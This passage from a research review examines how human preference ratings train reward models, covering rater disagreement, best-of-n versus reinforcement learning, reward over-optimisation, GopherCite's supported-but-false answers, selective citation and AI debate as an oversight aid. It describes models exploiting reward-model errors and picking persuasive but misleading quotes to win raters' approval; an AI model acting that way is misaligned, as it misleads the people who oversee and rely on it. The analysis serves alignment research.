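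A follow-up gives better evidence that expertise matters. The experts reviewed 151 cases in which they and the LLM judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, and they usually saw the judge's reasoning. They insisted on their own verdict about equally often whether the topic was their own or only near their field. When they didn't insist, they were more likely to adopt the judge's verdict on topics near their field and more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion on their own topic. If people who know less are easier to persuade with a plausible explanation, a confident answer could also persuade a rater who doesn't know the subject.

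The experts also valued different qualities. One expert's rankings followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to these personal standards and doubt that it is random error.

Ranking these groups of raters by their agreement rates would be a mistake, because each study used a different task and counted ties differently.

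| | Nakano and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 56 contractors | 13 experts in seven fields | 5 experts, mostly in computer science |
| Material | Two answers with references | Two answers, mostly without references | Three research reports |
| Time | About 10 minutes | 15–30 minutes | 45–50 minutes |
| A tie against a choice | Half an agreement | No ties allowed | A disagreement |
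| Agreement | 73% | 80% | 55% |

Hwang and colleagues write that their agreement rate would rise from 55.0% to 82.9% if they followed OpenAI in giving half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks an answer. That can't be correct, because half credit would add only 22.5 points even if every disagreement were of this kind. The 82.9% looks like the result of full credit, in which case half credit would give about 69%, close to WebGPT's figure.

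Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ. Hwang and colleagues found that the experts agreed 73% of the time when comparing a strong system with a weak one, but 55% of the time when comparing the two best systems. This is a problem for training, where the two answers often come from the same model or closely related ones. As models improve and their answers become more alike, agreement will probably fall, even among equally careful raters.

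Hwang and colleagues recommend that anyone checking a benchmark use overall preferences only to rank systems, and have people rate each quality separately if the benchmark scores it separately. They also advise researchers to report disagreements, the raters' expertise and the set of systems compared. The choice of raters should suit the purpose. Questions that depend on fine detail need raters who know the exact topic, but raters with broader knowledge may better predict what general users will think.

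### Votes without a settled preference

The physicists who disagreed about loudspeakers each had a clear reason for their choice, but Ghafouri and colleagues write about people who have no clear reason and might answer differently if they saw the same material again. They call an answer with no opinion behind it a "non-attitude", and an answer made up on the spot a "constructed preference". Other inconsistent responses come from people who misread the task, or who hold real but unsettled views.

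Their evidence comes from two datasets with repeated or very similar items. In PRISM, the dataset of scored AI responses, they found 683 cases in which one person rated near-identical material twice. In 136 of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points, and in 44 of those, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

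Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the split doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among votes in general. Many of the cases also involved greetings and thanks, which few people have any preference about.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. One rater gave 100 out of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

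The finding that 18.6% of prompts changed their majority harm label also comes from PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They then simulated panels of five raters, some drawn from everyone and others only from the more consistent half, and compared their majority verdicts.

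This shows that the choice of raters can change the outcome, but it doesn't show that the excluded votes were meaningless. Requests about the same type of harm can differ in severity, so a careful rater who separates mild requests from serious ones may look inconsistent on this measure. The more consistent half also rated content as 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other raters makes the panel stricter, which would change some verdicts even if everyone held firm views. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 prompts, compared with 17 for panels drawn from the more consistent half.

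PluriHarms raters also had a very different task from WebGPT raters. They rated how dangerous a request was on a scale, without seeing any answer, whereas WebGPT raters compared two answers side by side, with references and ten minutes to read them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

WebGPT's votes evidently contained usable information, which is the best reply to their argument. The reward model trained on those votes picked answers that raters clearly preferred to the imitation model's, which could hardly happen if most votes were arbitrary. Inconsistent raters can still be informative. Someone who would choose answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model represents such preferences. More elaborate models can also give less weight to erratic raters.

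This deals with random inconsistency but not with influences that push many raters the same way. If a confident tone sways most people, the reward model will learn to reward it, and a test with similar raters will seem to confirm that the answers have improved. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' votes the same way, but they have not tested this. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

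A direct test of raters' consistency on long-form answers would need fairly few extra ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of the items a second time, preferably in a different session. If WebGPT's raters had repeated their own verdicts far more often than the 73% of the time they agreed with each other, their disagreements would look like differences of taste. If not, many of their votes would look like guesses.

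### Assumptions that raters may share

Raters who agree can still be biased, because people with similar backgrounds may agree for reasons that others would reject. Nakano and colleagues looked for one such bias by asking WebGPT "What does a wedding look like?" and examining 64 answers. Twenty contained the word "America" or "American". Only four focused on a specific non-American culture (two on Croatian weddings, one on Vietnamese and one on Indian). By default, the answers often included a bride and a groom, and a father who walks the bride down the aisle.

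Eight answers pointed out that there is no standard wedding, but seven of those still included details typical of Western weddings. Two of the eight said only that there is no standard or typical American wedding, and one of those two received the reward model's highest score of all 64 answers. The model could usually describe a Vietnamese wedding when asked, but it seldom described one unprompted.

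Nakano and colleagues ran the test on the imitation model, which had learned from demonstrations and not from comparisons, so the raters' votes can't have caused this pattern. The contractors may still have influenced it through the demonstrations they wrote. Nakano and colleagues list the contractors' viewpoints as one possible cause, along with GPT-3's original training text, web search results and the research team itself. The test doesn't separate these causes. The top-scoring answer suggests that the reward model would not have corrected the assumption, though a single answer is weak evidence. A rater who shares the assumption has no reason to mark an answer down for it, and comparing that rater's votes with those of like-minded colleagues would not reveal the problem.

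## How a set of ratings becomes a single reward

WebGPT's raters judged sources, claims and several separate qualities, but Nakano and colleagues trained the final reward model only on a simplified version of the overall rating.

### What the label keeps

OpenAI merged "much better" with "better" on each side of the five-point scale. That left three possible labels: A won, B won, or the two tied. If y is 1 when A wins, 0 when B wins and 0.5 for a tie, the loss for one comparison is

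loss = −y × log(P) − (1 − y) × log(1 − P)

where P is the predicted probability that raters prefer A. If the reward model scores A 1 point above B and A wins, the loss is 0.31, whether the rater found A slightly better or far better. A tie gives 0.81, the average of the losses for a win by A and a win by B. The loss for a tie is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal, so every tie pushes the two scores together.

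Each label records only which answer won, so the gap between two scores measures how reliably one answer beats the other, not how much better it is. If 95 of 100 raters find A slightly better than B, a reward model that fits these votes scores A about 3 points above B. If 73 of 100 find C much better than D and the rest slightly prefer D, the model scores C only 1 point above D. A small improvement that everyone notices, such as tidier paragraphs, can therefore get more reward than a large one that a quarter of raters miss, such as the removal of a subtle error.

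Nakano and colleagues don't explain why they merged the ratings. One possible defence is that raters differ in how freely they use "much better", so the extra detail may have been mostly noise.

The label also leaves out the reason for the vote. A may win one pair because B makes a claim without a source, and another because B never answers the question. The rater's marks on the claims would distinguish these cases, but the label for both is "A won". The reward model has to infer from thousands of such labels what the winning answers have in common.

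The reward model can therefore learn OpenAI's priority list for raters only from statistical patterns in their votes. It can learn that support matters more than completeness only from pairs in which one answer is better supported and the other is more complete. If the same answer is better on both, a vote for it fits either order of priority. If, for illustration, the two criteria conflicted in 5% of pairs, only 800 of the 16,000 training comparisons would show which one matters more, and raters would disagree about many of those. The list has five criteria, which makes ten pairs of criteria to put in order.

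### An attempt to use the other ratings

Nakano and colleagues did try to use some of the discarded information. They trained a reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well as the overall vote, by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the overall vote + λ × loss on the other ratings

Here λ sets how much the other ratings count. A model that must also predict which answer has more unsupported information, for example, might get better at detecting unsupported claims, which could help it predict the overall vote. But the extra task did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it hadn't been trained on. Nakano and colleagues still considered the idea promising.

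The experiment is weak evidence against using the other ratings. Raters could usually skip them, so the model may have had few examples to learn from. It also measured only how well the model predicted overall votes. Two reward models could predict those votes equally well even if one relied on support and the other on some property that usually accompanies it. They might still choose very different answers from a set of 64, which can include answers that have one property without the other.

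### More votes or a bigger model

OpenAI set aside about 5,500 comparisons to evaluate its reward models. It trained models of three sizes on different fractions of the remaining data and measured how often they predicted the raters' choices. Accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points when the number of comparisons doubled and by about 0.4 points when the number of parameters doubled, though the trend for parameters was noisier.

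The largest model had 230 times as many parameters as the smallest, or nearly eight doublings. At 0.4 points per doubling, that adds about 3 points of accuracy, less than two doublings of the data would add. But if the trend continued, gaining 5 points from more data would take almost seven times as many comparisons, about 110,000 in all. At ten minutes each, raters would need more than 18,000 hours. For scale, Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons of summaries, three times as many as OpenAI collected for WebGPT.

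A reward model's accuracy is also limited because even a perfect judge of quality can't predict every vote when raters disagree. Nakano and colleagues plot their reward models' accuracy against two human baselines, a single person and an ensemble of people. The closest figures in their text are the agreement rates of 73% between raters and 74% between raters and researchers.

A group of raters should do better than one person because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Ties aside, if WebGPT's raters disagreed only because each missed the better answer 16% of the time, the majority vote of three raters would match a fourth rater's vote 79% of the time, and a perfect judge would match it 84% of the time. If they disagreed only because they were guessing when neither answer was better, nobody could match a rater's vote more than 73% of the time. A reward model learns from many people's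 votes, so it could predict a rater's choices better than another rater can without being a better judge than people are at their best.

### Best-of-64 against reinforcement learning

The 68% preference for best-of-64 over the imitation model corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points on the reward model's scale, and the 58% preference for reinforcement learning corresponds to a lead of 0.32. Doubling the number of human demonstrations used to train the imitation model raised its score by only about 0.13 points. If that trend held, matching the gain from best-of-64 would take more than 50 times as many demonstrations.

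Nakano and colleagues found that some sampling is usually a good use of a fixed computing budget, but too much is wasteful. They settled on 4 samples for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to learn from one score at the end of an episode that can include up to 100 browsing actions. The score doesn't show which search, quotation or sentence earned it. Nakano and colleagues found that the writing accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. They therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same references after each episode, which made training about twice as sample-efficient.

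Reinforcement learning also took the model much further from its starting point. Best-of-64 can make any particular episode at most 64 times as likely as before. A standard measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P_new / P_start) over the new system's episodes. For best-of-n it is at most

log(n) − (n − 1) / n

which is about 3.2 for n = 64. OpenAI stopped training its largest model by reinforcement learning when the divergence reached about 12. A typical episode had by then become about 160,000 times as likely as under the imitation model (e^12), compared with about 24 times for best-of-64 (e^3.2). The penalty for this drift was small. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so a divergence of 12 cost only 0.24 points of reward.

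Some of that drift, such as a different order of searches, may have been harmless. But the reward model had been trained mainly on answers by the imitation model and by best-of-n systems. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this made it more robust when used for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, which produced answers less like the ones the reward model had been trained on.

Combining the methods brought little benefit over best-of-n alone. Both relied on the same reward model and could exploit the same errors. Reinforcement learning had also made the model's answers less varied, so best-of-n had fewer distinct answers to choose from. The 58% also partly reflects the strength of the imitation model, because careful tuning had already closed much of the gap that OpenAI first saw between it and the reinforcement learning model.

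### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Choosing the highest-scoring answers also selects for errors in the scoring, a problem known as over-optimisation. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. On average, only half of the top answer's lead in score over a typical answer then reflects better quality, and the rest is error.

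The outcome is worse if the reward model vastly overrates some rare kind of answer. With enough samples, one such answer will nearly always appear and get the highest score. Reinforcement learning can make that kind of answer common, because each high score increases the chance of similar answers.

A flawed reward model can still be a better target than the alternatives. Stiennon and colleagues found that heavy optimisation for their reward model made summaries worse, but also that people preferred summaries optimised for the reward model to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

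Because of over-optimisation, developers can't rely on a reward model's scores to evaluate the answers it has selected. Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a separate "validation" reward model on different comparisons and used it to score the answers the original model picked. If the original overrates an answer because of a quirk in its training data, the validation model probably won't overrate it too.

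They also found a cheap way to estimate how well best-of-n would do. They sampled N answers to a question, where N is at least n, and ranked them by the original model's score. If someone draws n of these answers at random, the chance that the answer ranked i-th from the bottom is the best of the draw is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the validation scores by these chances gives the expected result. An invented example with four answers and best-of-2 shows how it works.

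| Answer | Original score | Validation score | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/6 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2/6 |
| Z | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3/6 |

Best-of-2 raises the average of the original scores from 0.40 to 0.92, a gain of 0.52 points, but raises the average of the validation scores by only 0.30, from 0.25 to 0.55. Much of the apparent improvement comes from the original model's high score for Z.

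In OpenAI's tests, the validation model predicted human preferences well for best-of-n with up to 64 samples. Nakano and colleagues found it less dependable after reinforcement learning. They also expected it to overestimate the quality of answers chosen from many more samples, because selecting from enough samples eventually exploits the validation model's errors too.

A validation model can't correct for tastes that the raters share, either, because both reward models will learn them.

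### How well newer reward models match human judgements

Many newer reward models still output a score, as WebGPT's did. Others are language models that compare the answers in writing and name a winner. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds on 7,323 comparisons of long-form answers, with results for models as recent as GPT-5 (2025). The questions came from Reddit and from Chinese exam papers. Annotators with relevant training compared each pair with a reference answer and chose the more complete and informative response, or called a tie. The pairs were deliberately close, such as two human answers with similar numbers of votes.

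Two score-based Skywork reward models matched the annotators on 52% and 54% of pairs, about the same as ROUGE at 53%. Reward models that reason in writing before they choose reached 58% and 60%, and GPT-5 reached 62.5%. Three human judges with doctorates scored in the seventies.

Ties explain little of this. The score-based models could produce a tie only if the scores of the two answers were equal to three decimal places, so they almost never did. But excluding the tied pairs raises their accuracy only to 55% and 58%, which implies ties made up about 4% of the English comparisons and 8% of the Chinese.

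The close pairs and the unusual task probably matter more. Fan and colleagues asked annotators to reward agreement with a reference answer, whereas ordinary reward models learn from general preferences. Xu and colleagues collected expert comparisons without reference answers. GPT-4o matched the experts on 70% of these comparisons, and the best model tested matched them on 74%. The experts agreed with one another about 80% of the time.

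Answers based on retrieved documents are also harder to judge, because a judge must check them against long source texts. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models on 1,485 pairs of such answers. The best, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers, chose correctly 78.3% of the time overall but only 68.1% on pairs that tested citations. Across all the models, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on citations than on general helpfulness. Many of these models, which all date from 2024 or earlier, score above 90% on general benchmarks.

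The "correct" choices in that benchmark came from four commercial language models, which rated each answer on several qualities. Jin and colleagues averaged the ratings and kept pairs of answers whose averages differed by a moderate amount. On a sample of 300 pairs, the labels correlated at 0.84 with human judgements, but at only 0.78 for citations.

When the same four models also took the test and were asked simply which answer was better, they matched the labels they had jointly produced only 60% to 69% of the time. Averaging four judges removes some individual error, which may explain part of the difference. But the result also suggests that a model's overall verdict can differ considerably from the sum of its own separate ratings.

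*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, pairs research reports of similar length and quality, most of them between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. The best score-based reward model picked the better report in 68% of pairs, while GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, did so in 92%. When GPT-4.1 had to choose among three reports, it found the best one only 60% of the time.

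The language models did well only when they compared reports side by side. When they scored each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by about 25 points on average, because they gave many reports the same few scores, most often 80 or 85. A score-based reward model also rates one answer at a time, but training on comparisons forces it to spread its scores out.

| | LFQA-E | RAG-RewardBench | DeepResearch RewardBench |
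|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Long-form answers | Answers from retrieved documents | Research reports |
| Source of the labels | Human annotators | Four language models | Language models with rubrics, then human checks |
| Best specialised reward model | 60% | 78% | 68% |
| Best general-purpose model | 62.5% (GPT-5) | 70% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 92% (GPT-4.1) |

The 92% measures how often GPT-4.1 matched labels that Liu and colleagues took from language models, not how often it predicted human votes. Those models scored the reports against detailed rubrics, and people then removed cases in which they completely disagreed. Such labels may be easier for a language model to match than a person's free choice.

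*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tests a reward against human preferences between research reports. Its learned rubrics, which list criteria for each question, predict those preferences about 65% of the time. That is well below 92%, but human votes on such reports are hard to predict. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed with one another on only 55% of pairs, though under a stricter rule for ties.

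## Support from a source as a substitute for truth

A reward model can learn to penalise false claims only if raters tend to vote against them. OpenAI had WebGPT's raters judge whether claims were supported because the raters could seldom tell whether they were true, so the training relied on supported claims usually being true. The clearest test of that assumption comes from GopherCite, the DeepMind system that quotes its sources. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had raters mark whether each answer was supported and, for one difficult set of questions, also had people judge whether the same answers were true.

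### One claim, one quote

GopherCite sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and does no further browsing. It reads long stretches of the returned pages, then writes a short claim followed by a page title and a quote. During generation, the software restricts the quote to text that appears word for word in a retrieved page. The quote is therefore always genuine, but it may not support the claim.

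DeepMind built the system on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model, and collected no human demonstrations. It showed Gopher a few examples of the format, sampled tens of thousands of answers, and trained the model on about 5,000 that raters had approved. It then collected votes on the new model's answers, trained again, and repeated the cycle.

Raters saw two answers to a question, each with its quote, and judged whether each answer was plausible and supported before choosing between them. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the quote was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". It did not count as supported if the rater needed any further information or happened to know that the answer was false. When only one answer was both plausible and supported, raters were to prefer it. Otherwise they could choose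 by helpfulness, brevity or natural English.

An answer can be plausible or supported without being both. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why. Asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the town's team. Raters marked this as plausible but not supported, because the quote doesn't mention the county or the river.

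GopherCite's raters were told not to search the web, and the screen showed them the page's title but not its address. The printed instructions also describe every quote as coming from Wikipedia and tell raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. WebGPT's raters were at least asked how much they trusted each source. GopherCite's definition of support depends on whether the quote convinces the rater, so a persuasive quote that proves little can count as support.

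### Raters who agreed with the researchers

DeepMind selected raters by how closely they agreed with its own researchers. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already judged. Only 24 of the people agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time, excluding ties, on plausibility, support and overall preference. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, all in the UK, with English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree.

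The 85% was an entry requirement on a short test, so it isn't directly comparable with the 74% agreement between WebGPT's raters and OpenAI's researchers, which also counts ties as half. Someone who would agree with the researchers on 75% of pairs in the long run has about a 23% chance of matching them on at least 17 of 20. A screen like this makes votes more consistent, but it also favours people who share the researchers' blind spots.

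The selected raters supplied all of the training data, including 33,242 rated pairs for the reward model. That model had 7 billion parameters and learned two tasks at once:

loss = ½ × (loss on the preference) + ½ × (loss on the supported-and-plausible mark)

Each answer gets a single yes-or-no mark, with a yes only if it passes both tests. OpenAI had tried a similar addition for WebGPT and dropped it after finding no significant gain. In GopherCite, the extra term trains the reward model directly on which answers the raters considered well supported, rather than leaving it to learn this from wins and losses. But the reward model received only what the raters saw, so neither could detect a contradiction between the claim and the sentence after the quote.

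### How often the answers were supported

DeepMind tested the system on filtered parts of two datasets: 115 questions from Natural Questions, most of which have short factual answers, and 121 from ELI5. Several raters judged each answer, and DeepMind used the majority verdict.

| Answers that raters found supported and plausible | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, before any use of the reward model | 50% | 36% |
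| Best system | 80% | 67% |
| Best system, answering only 70% of questions | About 90% | About 80% |

The best system on Natural Questions picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, and the best on ELI5 combined reinforcement learning with picking the highest-scoring of 16. The margins of error are six or seven points. For comparison, raters approved 83.5% of the Natural Questions dataset's own answers when these came with the paragraph a human annotator had chosen as evidence.

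In the last row, the system could decline to answer. GopherCite replied "I don't know" if its best answer's score fell below a fixed threshold. The reward model's score was a better guide to when to decline than the probability the language model gave its own answer. One threshold worked for all questions, which is a little surprising because training on comparisons fixes only the gaps between the scores of answers to the same question. The supported-and-plausible mark applies to each answer on its own, so it may have helped put the scores for different questions on a common scale.

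Declining also discards many good answers. If 80% of all answers are good, and the model attempts 70% of questions and answers 90% of those well, then about 57% of the withheld answers were good. On ELI5 the same calculation gives about 36%. Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how much worse a badly supported answer is than no answer.

Raters did not always prefer answers supported by a source. When DeepMind compared GopherCite with the top Reddit answers on ELI5, raters preferred GopherCite 42.9% of the time, counting ties as half. WebGPT's 69% against Reddit answers came from a very different test. OpenAI had removed all citations, whereas DeepMind kept them and used only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, and such answers are better than the average Reddit post. GopherCite's claims were also shorter, and Menick and colleagues report that raters often chose by an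 answer's structure when the content was similar. In the instructions for this test, DeepMind told raters that "convincing answers are better".

### Supported but false

Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, show how far support and truth can diverge. Menick and colleagues had raters evaluate the same GopherCite answers in two ways. In one evaluation, raters saw each claim with its quote and applied the usual tests. In the other, they saw the claim without its quote, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers from the dataset, and judged whether it was truthful and informative. A truthful answer had to be literally true of the real world, and an informative one had to reduce the uncertainty the question raised.

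Raters judged 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% truthful and 22.2% both truthful and informative. Even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible, more than 60% of the supported and plausible answers, or 36.9% of all answers, were not rated truthful.

Gopher without quotes scored 21.2% on truth and informativeness together, so training the model to cite sources had brought almost no gain. Gopher did better than GopherCite on truth alone, at 31.0%, partly because an evasive reply counts as truthful and DeepMind had trained GopherCite always to give a direct answer.

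GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible. The instructions said that an answer known to be false was not supported, but the raters' comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues note that the training data hadn't covered such cases, so their quality checks never revealed the problem.

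The separate evaluations make these two answers look more dangerous than they are. The raters who judged truth saw only the word "wings", but someone who reads it beside a quote about a slogan is unlikely to be misled. TruthfulQA's questions were also chosen to provoke errors, so the share of supported answers that are false should be much lower on ordinary questions. But a novel and an advertising slogan are easy to recognise. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would be less likely to notice that a quote was ironic, outdated or about something else.

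A deeper problem with the format is that it works less well for misconceptions that few people have refuted. In the Red Bull question, the true answer is that the drink doesn't give you wings, but hardly anyone has written a page to say so. A system that must quote a source will therefore find it much easier to support the false answer. When GopherCite was asked what percentage of the brain people use, it correctly answered "all of it", because many writers have debunked the popular figure of 10%.

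Other true claims are also hard to support with a quote. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to go through the occupations of every president. Menick and colleagues also give the statistical claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", which no single passage can settle. If raters mark down whatever lacks a quote, training discourages such claims even when the system could work them out correctly.

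### Why WebGPT did better

WebGPT did far better on the same benchmark, where 54% of its answers were both true and informative.

| TruthfulQA | Gopher | GopherCite | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 31.0% | 22.4% | 75% |
| True and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% | 54% |

The gap between WebGPT's two figures means that about a fifth of its answers were true but unhelpful. A small part of this gap was accidental, because OpenAI cut the answers to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence. This left about 3% of the answers empty, and an empty answer counts as true. Evasion explains much more of GPT-3's truthfulness. With a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, yet WebGPT was still truthful more often.

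Nakano and colleagues credit WebGPT's incentive to prefer reliable sources. The contrast with GopherCite fits this explanation, since DeepMind gave the model Google's search results regardless of their source. But better sources would not have prevented the errors about Red Bull and the firemen, because those answers took their sources out of context. A page that reports a slogan can be accurate, and so can a plot summary.

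WebGPT could also search several times, combine several quotes and write a full paragraph, so it had more room to explain that a belief was a myth or that a line came from a novel. The two systems also started from different language models, and different people judged their answers. We therefore can't tell how much the emphasis on reliable sources contributed to the gap between 22% and 75%.

Nakano and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for falsehoods that a model's training objective rewards, and distinguish them from falsehoods that occur because the model fails to meet that objective. "Wings" is an imitative falsehood because raters approved it, while an invented date is usually a failure to meet the objective. More votes under the same instructions would reduce the invented dates, but could make answers like "wings" more common.

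### Raters see only the chosen evidence

A more serious problem with support as a standard, which both teams raise, is that the system that writes the answer also selects the evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a real study. A rater may find it convincing without knowing that several other researchers failed to reproduce the result. The quotes are genuine and support the claim, but a fair reading of the literature would suggest the opposite. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that WebGPT's procedure rewards this kind of selective citation.

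Best-of-n makes this more likely, even if the model has no tendency to mislead. Suppose one browsing session in twenty happens to end with a persuasive quote for a false answer. With 64 sessions, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) that at least one will. If raters tend to prefer a confident answer with a clear quote to a hedged summary of mixed evidence, the reward model will learn to pick such sessions.

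Nakano and colleagues thought they saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's habit of accepting the assumptions behind a question. They took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the affirming question asked why the government had faked it. Models of all three sizes tended to give inaccurate answers more often when the question was affirming. But the test had only 60 questions, and the researchers counted an answer as inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims. The models also rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on this. The experiment justifies further study, but it doesn't show that WebGPT was selecting evidence to please.

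More recent research suggests that the choice of evidence strongly influences readers. In an experiment with an AI fact-checking system, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that participants gave the most weight to the underlying evidence, whether or not the system also explained its verdict. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared retrieved passages with explanations written by a language model. Both helped people check answers more efficiently. The explanations made people rely on the AI more and miss some of its errors, while the passages made them rely on it less, sometimes too little.

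These findings favour quotes over a model's own explanation of why it is right. But the retrieval tool in that comparison only gathered relevant passages, without recommending a verdict. A system trained on votes is rewarded for quoting passages that favour its own answer, so readers who sensibly rely most on the evidence will be relying on a biased selection.

### Debate as a remedy

Both teams suggest debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue before a human. For a sourced answer, one model would look for evidence supporting a claim, another would look for evidence against it, and the rater would see both. If the first model cites a study that nobody could reproduce, the second can win by quoting the failed attempts. Over many rounds of training, misleading quotes should become a losing strategy.

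Debate could also help with claims that no quote can establish. For example, the claim that no US president was an AI researcher can stand until the opponent names one who was, so nobody has to list every president's occupation. Menick and colleagues think statistical claims would need something stronger.

The method works only if contrary evidence exists, the opponent finds it, and the rater can tell which side has the better case. The Red Bull answer would survive if both sides could use only quotes, because the opponent would have no denial to quote. It would fail if the opponent could also argue that the quote describes a slogan. Menick and colleagues accept that a truthful system will need to make arguments from common sense as well as quote sources.

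### What happens when people judge both sides

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge sourced arguments about COVID-19. The 68 participants, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, judged claims true or false before and after three rounds of discussion with AI systems. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated opposite sides, while in the others a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. All the AI systems received reference sources to cite.

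Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a lone adviser fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The average changed little with a lone adviser because correct advisers raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, while incorrect ones lowered it from 61% to 37%. Among people who started with the right answer and then met an adviser using sources to argue for the wrong one, only 49.3% still gave the right answer at the end, which illustrates how cherry-picked sources can persuade people to abandon a correct belief.

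The comparison overstates debate's advantage over most systems, because they are right more than half the time. If people responded to a more reliable adviser in the same way, a lone adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them more accurate than debate did. Debate offers more protection when the lone system is often wrong or someone has reason to make it wrong on purpose. Rahman and colleagues also supplied the sources, so the debaters did not have to find contrary evidence on the open web.

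A trial by Google DeepMind comes closer to the work of WebGPT's raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check individual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output, while a debate group saw two full outputs, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

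The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had little confidence. People without its help, who could still search the web, judged 69.3% of them correctly. Search results and selected quotes raised accuracy to 73.3%. Debate did not improve accuracy and did significantly worse than the quotes alone.

People who saw a single output with its reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters on sentences that the fact-checker had got wrong. Debate, which showed people two opposing outputs, removed this effect, but it also removed the benefit on sentences that the fact-checker had got right. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the debate. Showing the quotes without a verdict gave the best balance, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and doing no measurable harm where it was wrong.

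The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Rahman's participants started from their own opinions and could question the debaters over three rounds, whereas Jain's raters could do their own research and saw only one exchange. Debate may therefore improve on an uninformed opinion without improving on a web search. Also, no one had trained Jain's fact-checker to win debates or expose an opponent's weak quotes.

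The success of the plain quotes supports a separate search for evidence more than it supports GopherCite's self-citation. Jain's fact-checker was trained to reach the correct verdict and looked for evidence about a sentence that another model had written, whereas GopherCite quoted evidence for its own claim. In a later round, when the raters had become better at the task, the quotes no longer helped significantly, and output that included the fact-checker's verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. The five contractors who supplied about half of WebGPT's data had plenty of practice, so they may have had less to gain from such help than Jain's early participants.

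### When a model is the judge

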